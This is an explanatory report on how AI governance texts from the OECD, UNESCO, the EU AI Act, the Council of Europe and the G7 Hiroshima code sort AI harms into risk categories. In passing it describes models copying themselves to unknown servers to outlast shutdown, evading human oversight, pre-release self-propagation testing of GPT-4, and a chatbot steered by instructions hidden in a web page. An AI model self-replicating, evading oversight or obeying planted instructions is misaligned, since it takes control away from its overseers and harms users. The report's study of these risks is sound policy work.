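# How international AI governance codes classify harms into risk categories

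## What a risk category is and what it does in a governance text

Since 2019, governments, international bodies and technology companies have published many texts on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Nearly all of them list dangers, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks, discrimination, disinformation and people losing control of the AI system. Each entry on such a list is a risk category, a named group of possible harms that someone is supposed to assess, report, limit or prevent.

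Some lists of risk categories have four entries and others have two dozen, and an item near the top of one may be missing from another. Some of these differences reflect disagreement about facts, such as how much an AI model helps a would-be poisoner. Many others arise because the lists group the same harms by different rules, for readers with different legal duties.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is damage, such as an injury, a lost job or a rigged election. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk is the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024, defines risk this way (European Commission, online text). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses the same definition.

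The Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Many risk analysts multiply them. By that method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths equals a one-in-a-million chance of ten thousand deaths, since each comes to 0.01 expected deaths, but many people would worry far more about the larger disaster. How much of a list covers rare catastrophes rather than frequent small injuries depends partly on whether its drafters share that worry.

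In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, proposes the term "AI incident" for an event that involves actual harm and "AI hazard" for one that involves potential harm. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to that paper, lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

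Suppose a chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to lie down and see how he feels in the morning. The exchange is a hazard if he ignores the advice and calls an ambulance, and an incident if he follows it and dies. The risk depends on how many people ask such questions, how often the answer is wrong, how often people act on a wrong answer, and how severely they are harmed.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That is a rate of hazards and doesn't show how many people would have followed the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial, comes closer to real use. Its 1,298 participants, some of whom had a language model's help, tried to identify the condition and choose what to do in ten medical scenarios. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of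 risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reported that the models' inaccurate and inconsistent information put people who seek medical advice at risk. The three models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the trial is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) divides risk assessment into an identification stage, which finds the hazards, and an analysis stage, which judges their likelihood and severity. A list of categories belongs to identification, so including an item doesn't indicate how likely the harm is. Drafters also freely mix hazards and harms in these lists. For example, the Hiroshima code, which the G7 group of rich democracies issued in 2023, lists both models that copy themselves, which is a hazard, and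 discrimination, which is a harm.

### How far each kind of text binds anyone

Principles are the loosest kind of governance text. The OECD's AI Principles of 2019 set out values that governments endorse, with no penalty for breaching them. A declaration records what governments agreed at a meeting, and its weight is political. It can still lead to further work. The leaders who met at Bletchley Park in 2023 issued a declaration and also gave the mandate for the International AI Safety Report. Scientific reports like this one are not binding. The report, by Bengio and colleagues, makes no specific policy recommendations, although nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the draft.

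Voluntary codes address companies directly. The Hiroshima code, archived in full as AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems and lets each country apply it in its own way. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU code) is also voluntary, but the experts who led its drafting describe it as a tool for meeting obligations that the AI Act already imposes. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code's part on severe risks. A company that doesn't sign must therefore satisfy the Act another way. The drafters assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would fall under these obligations.

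Treaties and regulations are law. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and usually reaches companies only through those states' own legislation. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, though often in stages. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the Act's bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025.

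Drafters of these kinds of text borrow categories from one another. The EU code's drafters chose the risks that every signatory must assess "taking into account international approaches", so an idea from a declaration with no legal force can become part of a company's compliance work.

### Five ways to sort one bad answer

The man with chest pain lands in a different box depending on the rule of sorting.

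Lawyers tend to classify harms by the interest affected. Article 1 of the AI Act, in AGORA's copy, names health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The EU code has five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under this approach, the chatbot's answer belongs under health, though the code's term is *public* health, and bad advice to one patient may not qualify. If the chatbot also gives worse advice to some ethnic groups than to others, the same flaw also falls under fundamental rights.

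Bengio and colleagues sort by cause instead. In malicious use, somebody sets out to do harm. In a malfunction, a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks arise from the way widespread AI changes behaviour, organisations or society. Bengio and colleagues class wrong medical answers as malfunctions, a problem of reliability. But if the chatbot had given the man the same answer because an attacker hid instructions in a web page it read, that would be malicious use. If patients in general had stopped questioning such tools' answers, the case would look systemic.

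"Systemic" can mislead readers who move between texts because its meaning changes. Bengio and colleagues use it for effects that do not come directly from what AI models can do. The AI Act reserves "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale.

Sorting by model capability focuses on what a system could do if misused or acting on its own. The EU code lists fourteen capabilities as possible sources of risk, from offensive hacking and weapons knowledge to evading human oversight. None of them fits the chatbot, which is not good enough at medicine. The code lists unreliability and the tendency to "hallucinate" (present false information as fact) in a separate group of propensities, so a list of dangerous capabilities alone would not cover the man's case.

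When a code sorts by use or sector, a system's category depends on the product. The AI Act relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which it takes from the maker's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software sold for sorting emergency patients falls under medicine, but a general assistant that does the same task does not. However, the Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for products that people predictably use in other ways.

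The last method ranks by seriousness. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers: unacceptable uses, which the Act prohibits; high-risk uses, which it regulates tightly; limited-risk uses, which carry transparency duties; and minimal-risk uses, which it largely leaves alone. A system's tier depends on what the system is for and determines how strict the rules are, but it doesn't identify the kind of harm to look for. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, guidance from a German regulator, places customer service chatbots among the applications with few rules or none. If such a chatbot gave the fatal advice, the death would still meet the Act's definition of a serious incident despite the system's low ranking, because that definition is based on what happened.

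Few real lists sort risks by a single rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, divides risks by impact into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. But misuse is a cause, and "catastrophic" is a degree of severity. Research taxonomies (ordered schemes of categories and subcategories) vary just as much. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a widely used one from the company DeepMind, in which the chatbot would most likely fall under misinformation, and another, written for the general public, that has a category for physical harm.

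Even within one careful scheme, a single harm can fit several categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and classifies them in two schemes, one by cause and one by effect. The scheme by effect has 24 subdomains, and the chatbot's answer could go under false or misleading information, under overreliance and unsafe use (where the description mentions medical emergencies), or under lack of capability or robustness.

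### What a place on the list brings

How a code sorts risks can determine what a company has to do. The EU code specifies four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. Every signatory has to address all four, regardless of its own view of them. For each one, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It also sets measurable tiers, defined by what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

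The duties affect staffing and spending. Under the code, testers need relevant expertise and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 working days. Outside evaluators normally test the model too. Senior managers take responsibility for the risk, and the company sends a report to the EU's AI Office, usually before the model goes on the market. The company may proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

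Any other risk gets this treatment only if the company identifies it and concludes that it is systemic. The bad medical answer would be unlikely to qualify, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weaker models make medical mistakes too. If the answer contributed to a death, however, the company would have to send the authorities a first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

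The Hiroshima code places much lighter obligations on organisations. They "commit to devote attention to" seven listed risks "as appropriate", and the code sets no thresholds or deadlines.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined reporting on harms that no regulator presses companies to test. It scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of content moderators. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content better, but only the developer can say with authority where the data came from or what conditions the moderators worked under. In interviews, developers indicated that they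 give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help with product adoption or compliance.

Listing a harm does not always get it tested. The Hiroshima code names bias and discrimination and calls for public reports on them, but reporting on bias still fell. The comparison is loose, because the sample includes models from universities, governments and non-profits as well as companies. Still, naming a harm in a voluntary code seems to achieve little until a law or a customer requires action on it.

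Enforcement also requires someone to learn of the harm. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Overlap, gaps and measurement

Three questions help in judging any list. Do its items overlap? Do they leave gaps? Can someone measure them?

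Overlap between categories is often hard to see because texts use the same word for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one text means a model leaking personal details from its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. A practical check is to see whether two people, working separately, would put the same case in the same category. Slattery and colleagues have not yet formally tested their own schemes this way. Overlap does little harm where a list serves only as a search aid, and the EU code describes its five types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". It matters more once people count cases by category or use the categories to assign duties. For example, if the chatbot's errors are spread over three categories, they may look rare in each one.

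Gaps are common. The average list in the same collection covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% of the lists included risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues built the subdomains from existing lists, so comparing a list against them cannot reveal a harm that everyone overlooked. Some gaps are deliberate. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They left those subjects to other bodies, without concluding that the harms had shrunk.

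Measurement is the hardest of the three. *Name it to tame it* contrasts financial loss, which people can count, with reputational and psychological harm, which they mostly cannot. Numbers can also mislead. Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* began from the observation that such scores do not necessarily carry over to real settings. A regulator who relied on exam results would not be measuring how the models perform in those settings.

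The need for measurable categories also conflicts with the need for a complete list. Adding psychological harm or damage to democracy fills a gap, but both are far harder to score than a model's answers to a virology test. If drafters keep only the harms a laboratory can score, the list will be short and will leave out the case of the man with chest pain.

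## 2019 to 2024: categories built on rights, principles and types of use

The first international texts on AI started from what governments wanted to protect. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) traces them to public concern in the mid and late 2010s about fatal self-driving car crashes, discriminatory hiring algorithms, and misinformation on social media. Governments, companies and non-profits responded by publishing many sets of principles.

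### Values first: the OECD and UNESCO

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The G20 based its own AI principles on it within weeks, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

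These principles describe good conduct, so readers have to infer the harms. Fairness implies discrimination as the harm, and privacy implies exposure of personal data. Robustness and security imply accidents and hacking. Transparency implies harm to people who can't see or challenge the reasons for a system's decision, such as someone refused a loan. Accountability has no separate harm because it means making someone answer for all the others.

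Only one sentence in the OECD AI Principles comes close to listing risks. The 2019 version named privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The version revised in May 2024 names harmful bias, "human rights including safety, security, and privacy", and labour and intellectual property rights. It is a little odd that the revision puts safety and security under human rights, where an engineer would be unlikely to look for them.

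The same revision responded to generative AI, which produces text and images. Governments added references to misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI", and to deliberate and accidental misuse. They also called for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. This is the closest the Principles come to addressing loss of control.

The OECD named so few harms because it wanted a standard that would last in a fast-moving field, and its members acknowledged that future uses of AI were hard to foresee. A statement of values goes out of date more slowly than a list of dangers, but it gives a company much less to test.

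The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles and eleven policy areas follow from these values. A UNESCO brochure notes that all 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021.

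UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence also implies most harms only by stating the values they would violate, but its preamble is more explicit than any part of the OECD text. It mentions bias, discrimination, digital divides between and within countries, threats to cultural and biological diversity, and effects on animal welfare. Elsewhere the Recommendation warns that a few companies could come to control the supply of cultural content, and that AI might in the long run unsettle people's sense of their own agency. It rejects two uses outright, stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result.

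UNESCO's Recommendation barely mentions weapons. Its list of new ethical issues includes "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military applications, but does not discuss it further. UNESCO limited the text to matters within its own mandate, so the omission is weak evidence of how likely its members thought such harms were.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa call voluntary texts like these two "soft law". In their view, the harder task of turning a value such as fairness into something a company can implement still had to be done.

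### The AI Act ranks uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal ranked uses of AI in the four tiers already described.

The highest risk category in the EU's AI Act consists of banned practices. The 2021 proposal banned four: subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. Before the law passed in 2024, negotiators extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added four more practices: predicting that an individual will commit a crime, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or in schools, and sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as religion.

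The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, now lists nine bans. The ninth covers systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus added this ban, which takes effect in December 2026. Nearly all the bans protect dignity, privacy or equal treatment, and none concerns large-scale accidents or weapons.

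The high-risk tier covers AI that is a safety component in products such as surgical robots, and AI whose use is covered by Annex III, which lists eight areas.

| Area in Annex III | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety controls for road traffic or for water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions, scoring exams |
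| Employment | Sorting CVs, allocating work, monitoring staff |
| Essential services | Deciding on benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence, estimating the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to research and apply the law, influencing how people vote |

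A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the tier if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type, but a system that profiles people always stays in. Makers of systems in the tier must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

The European Commission says it concentrates on such decisions because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, so an applicant for a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether it treated them unfairly. Existing law gave some protection, but the Commission judged it insufficient. This reason explains most of the table, but not the second row, where the concern is that a failure could kill people.

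Below the high-risk tier, the Act requires only transparency. Chatbot makers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must label them. The Act adds no new duties for spam filters and most other software.

The Commission ranked uses rather than technologies because the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and because EU product-safety law already worked from a product's purpose. A rule about face recognition as such, for example, would have had to treat three different uses alike. Software that checks whether a traveller matches her passport photo falls outside the biometrics row. Software that picks her out of a crowd is high-risk, and the Act bans police from running it live in a public square in most circumstances.

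### Models without one purpose

Classifying risk by type of use works only when a system has a specific purpose. A CV sorter is made for one, but a large language model has no particular purpose, and the same customer may use it to write a wedding speech and to rank job applicants. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe these models as easy for anyone to operate and used in "countless contexts". They date the boom in these models to 2023, two years after the European Commission drafted its risk tiers.

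Lawmakers had two options for general-purpose models within the original scheme, and both were bad. They could call every such model high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, but then the full set of duties would have applied even when people used the model for low-risk tasks such as writing wedding speeches. Or they could place all the duties on whoever later chose a risky use, but a recruiter cannot inspect how another company trained its model.

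Under the adopted law, a firm that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can legally become its "provider" and take on a maker's duties. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, mainly to document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also deal with "systemic risk".

That second set of rules also addresses harms that classification by purpose cannot capture. Annex III does not cover asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, because no company sells a model for that purpose.

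### The Council of Europe's three headings

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it sorts harms under human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One article covers human rights, and the next covers both democratic processes and the rule of law (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report*, 2024).

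A later edition of that commentary (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the dangers its drafters had in mind: discrimination, gender inequality, damage to democratic processes, loss of dignity or individual autonomy, and repressive use of AI by states. The last item is unusual because most lists attribute harm to companies, criminals or the AI system itself, while here governments included their own conduct.

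The drafters took into account the OECD and UNESCO texts, the AI Act, the Hiroshima code and the declaration from the Bletchley summit. Yet their list omits weapons and loss of control. As with UNESCO, the organisation's mandate explains much of this omission. The treaty also leaves national defence outside its scope and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

"Democracy" here covers much more than elections. One part of Article 5 covers institutions, including the separation of powers, the independence of judges and access to justice. The other covers whether people have fair access to public debate, can take part in it, and can form their opinions freely. This category would include a faked recording of a candidate released the night before a vote, as well as software that let a minister steer cases towards friendly judges.

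The AI Act's high-risk list covers democratic processes only where a system is meant to influence votes. The Council of Europe treaty's category is broader, which makes it harder to evade but also harder to apply. The Council of Europe suggests that AI in welfare, credit, hiring, policing or targeted advertising could affect trust between citizens and government. On that reading, very few public uses of AI would fall outside the category.

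The treaty requires each state to assess the risks itself and has no equivalent of Annex III. States adopt measures that match the "severity and probability" of harm, and may rely on existing laws. The treaty applies existing human rights obligations to AI without creating new rights.

The treaty does not yet bind anyone. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. In late October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatures, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.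 Even if the other four ratifications had come that October, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

Ratification may change little inside the EU, because the EU has committed to applying the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, in a declaration reproduced on Overheid.nl. Norway has declared that it will instead apply the treaty's own principles and obligations to private companies.

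### Assessing rights one at a time

To help people use the three headings, the Council of Europe developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This guidance has no legal force. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four elements: analysing the system in its context, consulting the people it may affect, assessing risks and impacts, and planning how to reduce them.

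A city might want software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. In the first element of HUDERIA, officials would record the system's purpose, the data it uses and who it might harm, and ask whether software is a sensible way to address the problem. They would also look for risk factors, such as a record of discrimination in the benefits office. HUDERIA treats these factors as conditions associated with harm, not necessarily as its causes. Officials would then check the system against lists of concerns about rights, democracy and the rule of law, and decide how much further work the case needs.

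They judge each possible harm by its probability and its severity, which combines scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is. A wrongly flagged claimant, for example, might wait a week for a letter or lose the rent money. Scope is how many people the harm affects, for how long, and how vulnerable they are. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm, since the city can repay the missing money but may not be able to recover the family's flat.

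The AI Act has its own version, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires it of certain deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system and not those that build it. They are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first use, a deployer has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
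- which groups of people the system may affect, and what specific harms they face;
- who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and comments are open until 15 January 2027. The Commission is also recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the national authority that supervises the market. The duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the Act originally provided. Uuk (2026),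 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the same dates and adds that a draft notice will clarify which deployers the duty covers.

Other methods are already in use. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers and states that it is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method for these researchers rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

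Not averaging the ratings matters because an average can hide a serious harm. If the city's software had a grave effect on equal treatment, rated 4, and trivial effects on three other rights, each rated 1, the average would be 1.75. An official who saw only that figure would think the system fairly safe.

### The objection to tiers and rights

Risk tiers group very different kinds of harm together. The high-risk tier includes both CV sorters, which may reject older applicants without anyone noticing, and gas supply controllers, which may cause an explosion. Categories based on rights identify the kind of harm, but the harm is hard to measure. Dignity has no unit, for example, so two honest assessors may well disagree about whether a system's effect on it is moderate or severe.

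Defenders of the scheme can answer the first half fairly easily. The tier was meant only to determine, before anyone is hurt, who has to look for harm and how thoroughly. The maker then identifies the harm through risk management, and the deployer does so through a rights assessment.

The reply is weaker on measurement. It works best for discrimination, because the city can compare how often its software wrongly flags claimants from different groups, if someone has recorded which group each claimant belongs to. When an assessor chooses among four levels and gives written reasons, a regulator or court can also see how the assessor reached that judgement, even where no exact figure is possible. Courts have long decided whether an interference with a right was proportionate without putting a number on it.

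That works much less well for democracy. A wrongly flagged claimant can complain, and someone can check the file. If trust in government falls by a few points over five years, there is no such record to check, and no one assessing a single system could say how much of the fall that system caused.

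## 2023: the seven risks of the Hiroshima code and the shorter list of Bletchley

The risk tiers that the European Commission proposed in 2021 did not cover a chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen, but two lists that governments agreed on in autumn 2023 did. The G7 issued the Hiroshima code on 30 October, and 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November. Both texts classify risks by what the most advanced models can do, rather than by the purpose they are sold for. The Hiroshima code lists seven risks for companies to use when they test their models. The Bletchley list is shorter and vaguer, and both the United States and China accepted it.

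### Seven risks for testers

The first of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions is for developers to look for and reduce risks throughout a system's life. One method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the seven risks as areas for these testers to examine.

The first risk on the list is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The harm is mass injury or death, and the victims may never have used an AI model. The risk arises when someone wants to attack but lacks the skill, and a model can "lower barriers to entry" for developing, acquiring or using a weapon. For example, the model might explain a laboratory step that only a trained chemist would know. The code specifically mentions non-state actors, presumably because governments with weapons programmes already employ people with the necessary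 skills. This category covers only weapons, so if a student accidentally gassed a laboratory by following a model's bad advice, that would come under health and safety.

"Offensive cyber capabilities" covers finding a flaw in software, writing code to exploit it, and using that code in an attack. The attack harms whoever runs the software and whoever depends on it, such as the patients of a hospital whose records a criminal has locked. The G7 added a caveat that the same abilities have defensive uses and may belong in a system. A model's skill at spotting flaws is therefore not an automatic reason for its developer to hold it back, because software companies could use it to repair their own products. The danger depends on who gets the model first, which developers cannot determine by testing the model alone.

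Risks to health and safety can arise without bad intentions. A model that can operate the pumps at a waterworks may injure people through a simple mistake. Two systems that work well separately may fail together, for example if one responds to the other's routine test signal as if it were an emergency. The people at risk are those near the machinery and those who rely on critical infrastructure. The heading would also cover the chatbot that told a man with crushing chest pain to wait until morning, even though it controlled no machine.

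The code lists the risk of models copying themselves or training other models without saying who would be harmed or how. If a model has copied itself to a server that its developer doesn't know about, switching off the original won't stop the copy. A model that trains another could pass on its own faults, or produce a system more capable than any that people have tested. Either self-copying or training other models would be a step towards loss of control, a term the code doesn't use.

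The Australian magazine Information Age compared this item and the one on weapons to science fiction, and read them as tacit support for the view that AI threatens humanity as nuclear war does. The list doesn't justify that reading, because it neither estimates likelihood nor mentions extinction. The magazine also reported that developers had already tested models for such risks. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers checked whether the model could set up an open-source language model on a new server, which is a modest form of self-propagation.

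The code groups the more familiar "societal risks" with risks to individuals and communities. A model that has learned from past hiring decisions may score women lower, and a model trained on web pages may repeat someone's medical history. The code also lists the violation of "applicable legal frameworks" in this category. Read literally, that covers any illegal effect, so a model could pose this risk in one G7 country and not in another because their laws differ.

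Threats to democratic values and human rights could harm voters and anyone whose rights are infringed. The code names two ways these threats could arise, disinformation and harm to privacy. Disinformation is false content spread on purpose, and a language model makes it easy to write in bulk and adapt to each reader. The code does not explain how harm to privacy threatens democracy, but people who expect officials to read their messages may stop criticising the government. The code does not mention courts or access to public debate, both of which the Council of Europe's treaty includes under democracy.

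The last risk is that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". "Domain activity" presumably means a field such as banking. For example, every hospital in a city might use the same model to direct ambulances, and a faulty update might send them the wrong way on the night of a factory fire. This could harm anyone in the city who needed an ambulance, and the injuries could be of any kind. The largest example is a city, which is odd in a list that begins with biological weapons, because a pandemic would spread further.

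### What the G7 took from the White House

Three months before the G7 published its code, seven American companies accepted a similar list of risks in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). PYMNTS's *What's Missing from America's AI Safety Pledge?* names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first of the document's eight voluntary commitments is to red-team new models, with "significant attention" to five subjects. All five reappear in the Hiroshima code in the same order.

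| White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | CBRN risks | Added nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors |
| Cyber capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities | Added the word "offensive" |
| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Risks to health and safety | Added the heading and a mention of critical infrastructure |
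| Models that copy themselves | Models that copy themselves or train other models | Added training other models |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Societal risks, and risks to individuals and communities | Added privacy, data protection and other breaches of law |
| None | Threats to democratic values and human rights | New |
| None | Chain reactions | New |

The G7 plainly worked from the American text. The two texts' entries on cyber-attack share 27 consecutive words, including the whole caveat about defensive uses. Eight of the code's eleven actions correspond to the eight American commitments, including those on guarding a model against theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and marking AI-generated content. The other three deal with risk management policies, technical standards, and the data that go into a model.

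The White House had listed tool use, which is a system feature. The G7 put "health and/or Safety" above it, turning the entry into a category of harm with a much wider reach. Privacy was already in the American text as a subject for research, and the G7 moved it into the list for testers. The American text did not name disinformation, although its commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images addresses part of the problem.

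The G7 also loosened the obligation. The American companies promised to give the five subjects significant attention for every major public release of a model more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then available. Under the Hiroshima code, organizations need only give the risks attention "as appropriate", and the code does not define how powerful a system must be to count as advanced.

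### How the governments drafted it

The G7's original plan did not cover weapons. In April 2023 its digital ministers agreed on five principles for new technologies, which The Spokesman-Review listed as the rule of law, human rights, due process, democracy and the use of opportunities for innovation. When the leaders met in Hiroshima in May, they set up a working group on generative AI. Its topics included foreign information manipulation and the responsible use of the technology, according to a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

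The OECD then sent the member governments a questionnaire and published the results in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Canada's privacy commissioner, in remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, gave the ranking as disinformation first, then copyright, privacy, and exaggerated bias and discrimination. In a statement of 7 September, the G7 ministers (2023) said the report identified concerns about transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety "amongst others". They did not mention biological weapons or models that copy themselves.

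The United States brought those in. In July, while Japan was still collecting the members' opinions, the White House decided that the work was going too slowly and made its own push, according to *International rules for AI* (Table.Media, 2023), which cited information from Brussels. In its July text, the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. By October it was urging the rest of the G7 to adopt the companies' commitments, according to *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits* (Deutsch and Nardelli, 2023), which cited a leaked draft and unnamed officials.

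The EU also helped to write the text. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, describe the code and the principles behind it as based on EU and US drafts, so the items on weapons, hacking and self-replication probably came from the US. The item on democracy fits the subjects that the G7 had discussed since April, and members had already named disinformation and privacy among their main worries in the questionnaire. This is an inference from dates and wording, since the governments did not publish their negotiations. The origin of the chain-reaction item is less clear. The ministers did not explain it in September, or in December when they endorsed the finished framework.

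Outsiders had little time to comment. The G7 released draft principles on 13 October, and the European Commission gave the public until 20 October to respond, according to Covington (2023), a law firm. The code came out ten days later.

Negotiators disagreed about enforcement. Deutsch and Nardelli reported that the United States opposed any oversight of the companies, while the EU wanted a mechanism to check on them and publicly name those that broke the code. In the final text, the governments put the matter off, promising to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" in consultation with the OECD and others. The result was a questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), in which companies describe how they identify the risks in Action 1 and how they classify risks in general.

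A voluntary code suited both the Biden administration and the EU, for different reasons. The administration wanted regulation at home but could do little without Congress. The EU was already preparing binding rules in its AI Act, and the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the code as an international complement to them. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that members of the European Parliament said the code had directly inspired some sections of the Act. The paper's example concerns transparency, so it isn't evidence that the Act's idea of systemic risk came from the code's chain-reaction item.

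The G7 governments' public statements were mostly about values. The *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) refers to protecting individuals, society and "our shared principles including the rule of law and democratic values". In December the ministers of the G7 (2023) added that their work "shows that democracies can act quickly to lead the way". The G7 therefore meant the code partly to show what one group of states could do, and a heading on democratic values served that purpose whether or not a laboratory could test for it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa give a more practical reason for the G7 to act, which is that most companies developing advanced AI are based in its member countries, and compatible rules would spare them the cost of complying with several different sets.

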